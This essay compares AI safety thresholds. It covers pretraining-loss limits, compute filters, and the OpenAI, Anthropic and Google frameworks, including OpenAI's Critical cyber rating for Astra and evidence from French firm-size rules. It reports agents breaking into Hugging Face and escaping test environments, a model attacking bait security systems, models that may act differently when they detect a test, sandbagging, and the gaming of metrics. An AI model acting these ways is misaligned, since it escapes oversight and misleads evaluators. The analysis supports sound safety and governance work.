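In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which takes better algorithms into account. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual next tokens in a test text, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss.

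If a new algorithm produces an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, the loss stays the same, so a threshold based on loss would still apply to the model. Loss also summarises broad ability in one number and, unlike ordinary benchmarks, doesn't reach a maximum score. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet some concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's scale (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

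OpenAI's models are close to that range. Its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 0.761, and an internal model from November scores 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would take two and a half to four months to get from 0.732 to the range. The trend is uncertain because the data cover only 13 models, tested on text from OpenAI's own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden change may be an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

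Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it can't detect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compares the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the figures:

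| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses aren't comparable because each company uses its own test data and units. Even among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A model with a low loss is probably capable, but one with a high loss may be capable too.

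OpenAI's history supports him. As thezvi points out, its published data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A tier based on loss would have treated the two models as similar, even though reasoning models transformed what AI could do in between.

Kaplan also thinks a limit based on loss would be easy to manipulate. A company could change how it ends the pretraining run, add a second training objective, or let the test data's format drift from the training data's. Each can make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

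People disagree about how serious this is. Davidmanheim accepts that a company could quite easily sabotage its perplexity on a given dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. He also objects that loss per token isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If a text has a total loss of 1,000, a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 1.0, and one that splits it into 1,300 scores about 0.77, although they predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix that, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments aren't difficult. The companies would still need to test their models on the same text, so they couldn't use OpenAI's private code.

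Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining might make AI more dangerous. Companies that couldn't improve their pretrained models would probably apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller ones. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a mistake in how a task awards points can teach a model to pursue the score at the expense of what its developers wanted. More intense training amplifies the effects of such mistakes.

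His evidence comes from four Claude models that entered post-training at the same time. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be taking a test, which Kaplan acknowledged, according to 机器之心, so it may have behaved better only when it suspected it was being tested. A limit on pretraining would also change the amount of reinforcement learning, which this comparison doesn't vary. The results give some support to the idea that stronger pretraining helps with alignment, but much less to the claim that a limit would backfire.

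Some evidence also supports Pachocki. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve along with the models. Neither company has tested which effect is larger.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. These additions assess the danger more directly, but several are available only once a model is finished.

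### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They think a compute threshold should act as a first filter, identifying the models that developers and regulators ought to examine. That examination, including tests of dangerous abilities, would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Under their proposal, most other AI rules wouldn't depend on compute.

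When compute is used this way, flagging a harmless model does little damage. The developer notifies the government and runs some tests, and if the model turns out to be safe, the developer can avoid the expensive safeguards. The laws mostly follow this advice. SB 53 requires reports and plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations but prescribes no particular safeguards, and the EU lets providers argue that their model poses no systemic risk.

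The defence is much weaker against the opposite error. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to test it, so later tests can't correct the mistake. Suppose the filter misses 30% of dangerous models and the tests miss 5% of the rest. Together they miss 30% + (5% × 70%) = 33.5%, and even perfect tests would only reduce this to 30%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the filter's miss rate is no longer close to zero for a threshold of 10^26.

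Heim and Koessler correctly warned that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, and they recommended that regulators update their thresholds and add other measures. Their advice to count only pretraining compute is much weaker now that reinforcement learning accounts for so much of what models can do. Their argument for a first filter still holds, but the filter must now let far fewer models through unexamined.

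Lowering the threshold is the simplest change. Because the first stage should take little work, a regulator can tolerate many false alarms there. It could manage a few hundred notifications by 2028 but perhaps not a few hundred expert evaluations, so the lower threshold should probably trigger only a notification and some basic tests. The threshold would also need to be lowered regularly, which would be easier for an agency that can revise it by regulation than for a legislature that has to pass a new law each time.

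The power to designate individual models matters at least as much. The EU can place a model in the upper tier for its capabilities even if training it took fewer than 10^25 operations, so the threshold is just a convenient way to sort the clear cases. California's law has no such provision, and adding one would make its compute test much more defensible.

A policy could also sort models by their developer's total resources. If companies now spend much of their compute on experiments and synthetic data, a company's total compute may be more informative than the size of any single training run. Tiers based on developer size, like those in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, are a step toward this approach and would cover a leading company no matter how efficient its training became. But they would not cover a small team that copied the same methods a year later, when it would need only a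 sixth of the compute if training efficiency improved sixfold each year.

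## Sorting AI models by tested capability

A developer can also test a model on tasks that resemble a feared harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer, and give it stronger safeguards if it does well enough. This avoids guessing capability from training compute, so a small model that performs like a large one ends up in the same tier. The drawback is that the tier depends on the developer's judgement instead of a calculation that outsiders could check. Anthropic, which published the first framework of this kind in 2023, has found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

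### Astra's path through OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from threat models, which are specific accounts of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible path from the model to the harm, the relevant ability is measurable, and the harm is severe, out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger nobody can measure therefore gets no threshold, however severe it might be. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. OpenAI keeps a separate list of abilities that need more research, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

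OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical, which trigger specific commitments. A High ability makes an existing kind of attack considerably easier, and a Critical one makes an unprecedented kind possible. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them ("zero-day exploits") without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

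OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on every model in scope, each with a score chosen in advance as a warning sign. It checks what these tests suggest through slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more from the same model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the evidence and recommends a classification and safeguards. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

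Astra reached that group in August 2026. After a few days of testing, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had rated High. Without waiting for a firm answer, the company tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

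OpenAI gave a firm answer on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer once a hardened browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

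These results are striking, but they mostly concern browsers and an operating system, while the definition of Critical requires "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI had to judge whether success against a few such targets meant that Astra could succeed against many, and decided that it did. That seems right, given the harm that could follow from underestimating the model.

Astra was the first model to receive the designation, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It planned to give access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, and then more widely through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused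 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still get through, other software also checks for misuse. Further monitors check the model's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised. OpenAI warned customers that these monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute. An overhead that large is a good reason to sort models rather than monitor all of them equally closely.

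OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training runs for two weeks that summer because of an incident with a different model, not because of the designation. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counts at least three escapes from test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. Sorting by capability carries this risk because an accurate test requires switching off the model's refusals, so the company has to run the most dangerous version of a model to learn how dangerous it is. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

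The 2025 framework also has a much blunter rule for Critical models: OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In mid-August, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 August, four days before the designation, OpenAI restarted a large training run under new safety requirements. The restart may well satisfy the letter of the rule, since OpenAI had worked out its safeguards by then.

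OpenAI had decided in advance what would count as Critical, but decided only later what to do about it beyond stopping. This weakens Caputo and colleagues' main argument for tiers, which is that they force a company to decide on its response before a finished model is waiting for release. The definition was still useful because it gave OpenAI a reason to announce that Astra might qualify within a day of reaching that conclusion, and it gave outsiders a published standard to compare the evidence with.

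### How three company frameworks differ

Astra would have followed a different path at another company. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, has a threshold for cyberattacks but only one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has none, although Anthropic addresses some risks outside this policy. The newest versions compare as follows:

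| Framework | Dangers with thresholds | Levels | What a crossing leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | One threshold for each; ASLs now describe only existing safeguards | At least ASL-3 protections for the weapons thresholds; for the others, public reporting and safety goals |
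| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, loss of human control | Critical capability levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some dangers | A risk assessment before release, plus a written safety case at critical levels |

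The companies can set different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all worry about AI that speeds up AI research, because every other dangerous ability might then arrive sooner. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the acceleration looks likely to continue. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model that is a superhuman research scientist, or one that produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google's highest level is a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly the same cost. A company whose progress had tripled in speed because of AI could meet Anthropic's threshold but not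 OpenAI's.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. The July revision excluded cases in which AI does more and more of the research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A threshold for how much a model helps an attacker also needs a baseline. For weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. If the companies instead compared each model with its latest competitors, every release would raise the baseline for the next, and a series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any single release crossing a threshold.

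The companies do consider competitors when they choose safeguards. Google may accept a release more readily if a rival's model is just as capable and has few protections, because its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without similar ones, but it promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than that developer.

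The companies also differ on safety buffers. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that a model can't pass a critical level unnoticed between full assessments. If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold. Anthropic's first policy had a fixed sixfold buffer, but Anthropic dropped it in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. That decision is hard to reconcile with the advice of Caputo and colleagues to widen buffers where measurement is poor.

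### Biology and the "zone of ambiguity"

Biology has been Anthropic's hardest case. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), all models had to meet ASL-2, a basic set of protections that included published documentation, training against harmful answers, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons of mass destruction. That threshold depends on how much a person with the model could achieve in a laboratory, but the tests that Anthropic can run quickly and easily mostly measure the model's knowledge.

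Knowledge tests used to be good enough. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses won't be much help to a terrorist, so a fail was strong evidence of low risk. A pass is much weaker evidence of high risk, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 30% chance that its new model is over the threshold, and that 99% of models over the threshold would pass a knowledge test, as would 80% of those below it. A fail would reduce the chance to about 2%, while a pass would only raise it to about 35%. Once every new model passes, the company learns almost nothing from the test.

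This is the "zone of ambiguity", and the slow laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not resolve it. Anthropic expected evidence to go out of date quickly. Its 2025 policy called for a new full assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods, or sooner if performance on automated tests had risen by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring. A study that takes longer than six months is out of date by that standard when it ends.

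Slow studies are better at showing that a line of models is dangerous than at showing that the latest model is safe. If an old study found that a weaker model clearly helped beginners do dangerous work, that model's stronger successors would presumably help them at least as much. A reassuring result is less informative about a new model, which may have exactly the skills that the old one lacked.

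Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The company took this precaution in May 2025 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. Classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. Trusted users can get exemptions, and outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around the classifiers. The security measures aim to stop criminals and other attackers without government backing from stealing the model's weights.

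Adding the safeguards while in doubt was sensible. They may have prevented something terrible if the models were above the threshold, and if not, the mistake meant some unneeded engineering work and some blocked questions from honest biologists. Anthropic describes the cost to the company as reasonable. The filters also improved with use, and some other companies have since adopted similar ones.

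The same rule, which treats a possible threshold crossing as an actual one, would be much harder to follow one tier up. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which describes security that could stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company that may have crossed a threshold but can't provide the safeguards that go with it would have to stop work to follow the rule.

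Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could show its evidence to governments and competitors and persuade them to act. Ambiguity made this harder. Anthropic could protect its own models on a suspicion that they were dangerous, but others wanted proof, which it couldn't give them while it was unsure itself.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also reliable only if the model is trying and would behave the same way outside the test. Neither is certain if the model suspects it is being tested, as Fable 5.2 did more than the other three Claude models in Kaplan's comparison. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

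A model's ability to recognize tests is a serious problem for alignment evaluations, which measure how the model chooses to behave. OpenAI, for example, gave its models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would instead attack the surrounding security systems, which had been left as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. That might mean that Astra is better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or that it is better at noticing bait, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

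If a model suspects it is being tested, that is no reason to doubt a high score on a capability test. A model can't fake a working attack on a browser, for example, because the commands either run or they don't. Suspicion is some reason to doubt a low score, since the model could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The model would then be under-classified, which is more dangerous than being over-classified. But a model can suspect a test and still do its best, so suspicion alone doesn't show that it is hiding a dangerous skill.

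If a model is able and inclined to sandbag, OpenAI's framework calls for finding a way of testing that overcomes this, or else assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. Google treats the ability to sandbag as a warning sign in itself. One of the levels in its framework covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control.

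A model's ability to recognize tests matters more in the higher tiers. The developer of a weak model can argue that it couldn't cause a catastrophe. Once a model is capable enough to cause one, its developer has to argue that it wouldn't, or that something would stop it. Anthropic expects its own case about misaligned AI to shift from relying heavily on what models can't do to including evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. Such evidence is less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic also warns that if AI comes to do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers will have to consider whether it has tampered with the evidence.

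### Why Anthropic stopped listing future safeguards

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, in the hope that the company would know more later. In 2024 Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. In 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for the next level before reaching it, and observed that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be excellent at programming and mediocre at biology, so one number for the whole model is a poor guide to which protections it needs. Version 3, released in February 2026, no longer lists safeguards for models that don't exist yet.

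Anthropic now calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and the history of AI since 2023 lends some support to this view. Language models were essentially chat programs when the company wrote its first policy. Within three years they were browsing the web, writing and running code, and carrying out long tasks without supervision. A list written for chat programs could have omitted controls that agents need and required others that no longer made sense.

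The policy keeps its thresholds but now describes what a developer should be able to argue at each one, instead of listing required measures. For known chemical and biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, the argument has to cover well-funded teams with expert staff. At the threshold for automated research, it has to cover attackers backed by leading states and the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. The policy suggests measures that would probably be necessary in each case, but a developer with a better idea could use that instead.

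The weakness is that nobody has defined "strong". An inspector can check whether a company has each item on a list, but judging an argument takes expertise, time and access to the evidence. Anthropic concedes that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ideally judge the assessments. In August 2026 the company published a 186-page report and said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if the safeguards in the report are followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Few people outside the company could properly check an argument that long.

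Anthropic wrote version 3 partly because the earlier version was too rigid, and partly because it concluded that it could not promise the strongest safeguards on its own. It argues that if it stopped to build them while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The strong arguments are therefore recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic aims to follow but doesn't commit to unconditionally. Its firm promises are more modest, such as keeping protections at least as good as ASL-3 and publishing a risk report every three to six months. It still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained.

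In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund examined the change. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They think this makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a convincing signal to governments, because the company would be giving something up. A report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect.

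They also point out specific losses. The old policy had a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. At that threshold, Anthropic promised to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3 removed it and left only the much higher threshold for dramatic acceleration. It also moved security against theft by governments from the company's own commitments to its advice for the industry, and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

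Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old promise had an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without similar protections. Keeping the promise and using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old thresholds also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed them. Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep, and they note that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguard. They particularly like the risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use and explain why the company went ahead.

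Their defence depends heavily on those reports being candid, and their criticism on this point is harder to answer. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. They suggest inexpensive remedies, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and a board vote before very capable models are released. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness.

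Anthropic has since made some changes in this direction. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed internal access to complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Unless the trust requests one, an outside review is required only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

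## How developers respond to a threshold

When duties jump at a threshold, a developer slightly above it can gain by getting below it, or by appearing to. Suppose a rule applies to every product larger than 100 units, complying costs the developer 30, and each unit of size earns 2. A developer that wants to build a 110-unit product would earn 20 from the last ten units but pay 30 to comply, so it does better to stop at 100. One that wants to build a 120-unit product would earn 40 from the last twenty, so it builds the larger product and complies. The break-even size is 115 units, so no developer with these costs would build a product between 100 and 115.

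The developer that stops at 100 has changed the item being measured. It could instead build 110 units and report 100, which changes the measurement and pays best if the expected penalty is less than 20. It could also try to get the threshold raised to 110. Lobbying a legislature might cost far more than the 30 it would save, but a company that wrote the threshold itself only has to convince its own board.

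Some of these responses lead to more harm than others. Suppose harm is proportional to size and complying with the rule halves it. A product of 110 units then does 55 units of harm if it complies, 100 if the developer shrinks it to 100 units, and 110 if the developer files a false report or the threshold is raised. Shrinking also appeals only to developers near the threshold, whereas a false report can hide a much larger product if nobody checks, and a higher threshold can exempt a product of any size.

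AI developers could end a training run just short of 10^26 operations, make a model's pretraining loss look worse than it is, write themselves a generous assessment under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, or amend their own safety policies. There is much better data from employment law than from AI on whether companies actually do such things.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the labour ministry detailed information about its staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of such rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of manufacturers drops sharply at the threshold, from 416 firms with 49 employees to 160 with 50.

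The number of firms normally falls with size along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. In France the line bulges just below 50 employees and dips just above. Past the dip it continues at a lower level, because extra labour costs keep large firms smaller than they would otherwise be. From this drop, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the rules cost a firm as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The tax applies to the whole workforce once the firm has 50 people, so hiring the fiftieth costs one wage plus 2.3% of fifty wages, or about 2.15 times as much as hiring the forty-ninth.

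"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that French labor rules for firms with 50 or more employees cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. With flexible wages, small firms' profits rise by about 7%, because the rules push wages down and small firms don't have to follow them. Exempt firms may therefore have a financial reason to defend a threshold.

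In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found that the spike in firms with 49 employees appears only in the headcounts that firms report about themselves. This casts doubt on the account that firms respond to the threshold by staying small. Studies of the threshold have generally taken firm size from tax returns, where a wrong headcount brings no tax penalty and inspectors have little reason to check it. Payroll declarations list every employee, and errors in them can bring heavy fines. When Askenazy and colleagues used payroll records to calculate the headcount each firm should have put on its tax return, the spike disappeared.

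Firms were often careless, and only 10% to 20% reported the number of employees their payroll records implied, but carelessness doesn't explain the difference. The share that reported too few people jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Underreporting by one employee became much more common at a true size of 50, by two at 51, and so on, which always brings the reported total to 49. This pattern continued beyond 70 employees. Firms that reported too many people showed no such pattern.

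The false numbers also helped firms avoid having a works council. About 25% of firms that declared fewer than 50 employees had one, and the share jumped to about 60% once the declared number reached 50. When the researchers sorted the same kind of firms by payroll records instead, they found practically no jump. The law bases this duty on a third figure, full-time equivalents calculated month by month, which is hard to work out and isn't published, so unions and employees often have only the declared number to rely on.

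Some of the non-compliance was probably innocent. Firms that declared exactly 50 employees were less likely to have a council than firms that declared 51, apparently because some managers thought the duties began at 51.

These findings weaken the estimate of 3.4% of GDP, which assumes that firms above the threshold bear the full cost of the rules. Garicano and colleagues say their results hold up when they allow for evasion. Still, roughly 40% of firms that reported headcounts just above the threshold had no works council, and firms that under-reported their headcounts grew about as fast as the others. The threshold seems to have affected reported headcounts more than actual hiring.

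### What headcounts can tell us about AI

Both studies examine size but don't measure safety. A firm with 52 employees that reports 49 might not have a health and safety committee, but the researchers did not compare accident rates, so their results can't show whether its workers are in more danger. For AI, size is also an imperfect guide to harm because training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do.

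The French case is more useful for predicting which response developers will choose. Many firms chose the easiest one, which was to report a smaller number on a form that nobody checked. California's SB 53 similarly relies on developers to add up their own training compute. A regulator could catch false totals, at least for developers that rent computing power, by comparing them with the rental companies' usage logs, much as the French researchers used payroll records.

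Bunching would be harder to detect among AI models. France has hundreds of firms at each size near the threshold, while perhaps a few dozen models come near any given compute threshold, and many developers don't publish their totals. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them with far fewer. A developer trying to avoid the law would have no reason to stop so far below the threshold, so Jared Kaplan's explanation, that better algorithms made larger runs unnecessary, is a better fit than deliberate avoidance.

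### Pressure not to declare a threshold crossed

The most revealing evidence on capability thresholds comes from inside Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky described how the company's old safety policy affected its judgement. He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite that became version 3.

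Karnofsky worried most about two of the old thresholds, the ability to give substantial help to a state weapons programme and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. People generally understood that a model past either threshold would need protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of getting there within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar.

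Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He also thought it would do the public little good, because the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade competitors to stop. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

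Anthropic's response seems to have depended on how much more each tier required. The ASL-3 safeguards, one tier lower, took a lot of work but were achievable, and Anthropic adopted them while still unsure that its models needed them. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to work together on making the models harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. He concludes that a safety policy works best when its targets are ambitious but achievable.

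Karnofsky's solution was to separate the risk assessment from the penalty. Under version 3, Anthropic describes the risk in regular reports, and a bad result no longer automatically commits it to stop. He expects this to make honesty easier.

Several readers thought he had drawn the wrong lesson. A commenter called aysja argued that if the threat of a pause tempted Anthropic to misjudge risks, people should doubt its ability to govern itself. Removing the threat would reduce the temptation, but it would also leave the company free to release very unsafe models. In aysja's view, the conflict between profit and safety would remain and would grow as AI became more powerful. aysja was also unconvinced that ambiguity about whether a model is dangerous justified abandoning the thresholds meant to stop a dangerous one.

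Karnofsky replied that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, such as reluctance to admit a mistake, not orders from executives. He didn't think this showed a failure of governance, and he rejected the assumption that a stricter commitment is always less reckless.

Oliver Habryka, another critic, objected mainly to the original promise. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He had long considered security against state hackers unachievable, and had told people to expect Anthropic to change that commitment before having to meet it. Karnofsky accepted that such complaints were probably partly true but wanted more specifics about who had promised what.

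Karnofsky's account is good evidence of an incentive, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic put any model in the wrong tier. He had wanted the change for about a year, which gave him a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults, but the admission is also embarrassing for his employer.

I think aysja is right that removing the penalty removes much of the protection, and Karnofsky is right that a company will struggle to judge fairly when it would have to impose a ruinous penalty on itself.

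An outside body that classified the models would address both problems, because the penalty could stay but the company would no longer decide whether it applied. Karnofsky supports outside review but calls it experimental. Suitable reviewers are scarce, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them.

Version 3 kept some consequences for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, including outside review in some cases and a promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead. But Anthropic still decides when a model has crossed the threshold.

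### Learning or gaming?

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for most amendments. In October 2024, the company changed its threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching the threshold had automatically triggered stronger safeguards. After the change, it was a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it first had in mind, required ASL-3 safeguards.

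Anthropic's update seems to reflect learning. It also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research, so Anthropic wasn't only removing constraints. Anthropic also volunteered some failures, which a company trying to game its tests would probably have kept quiet about. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. Some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is, even if nobody intends that. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

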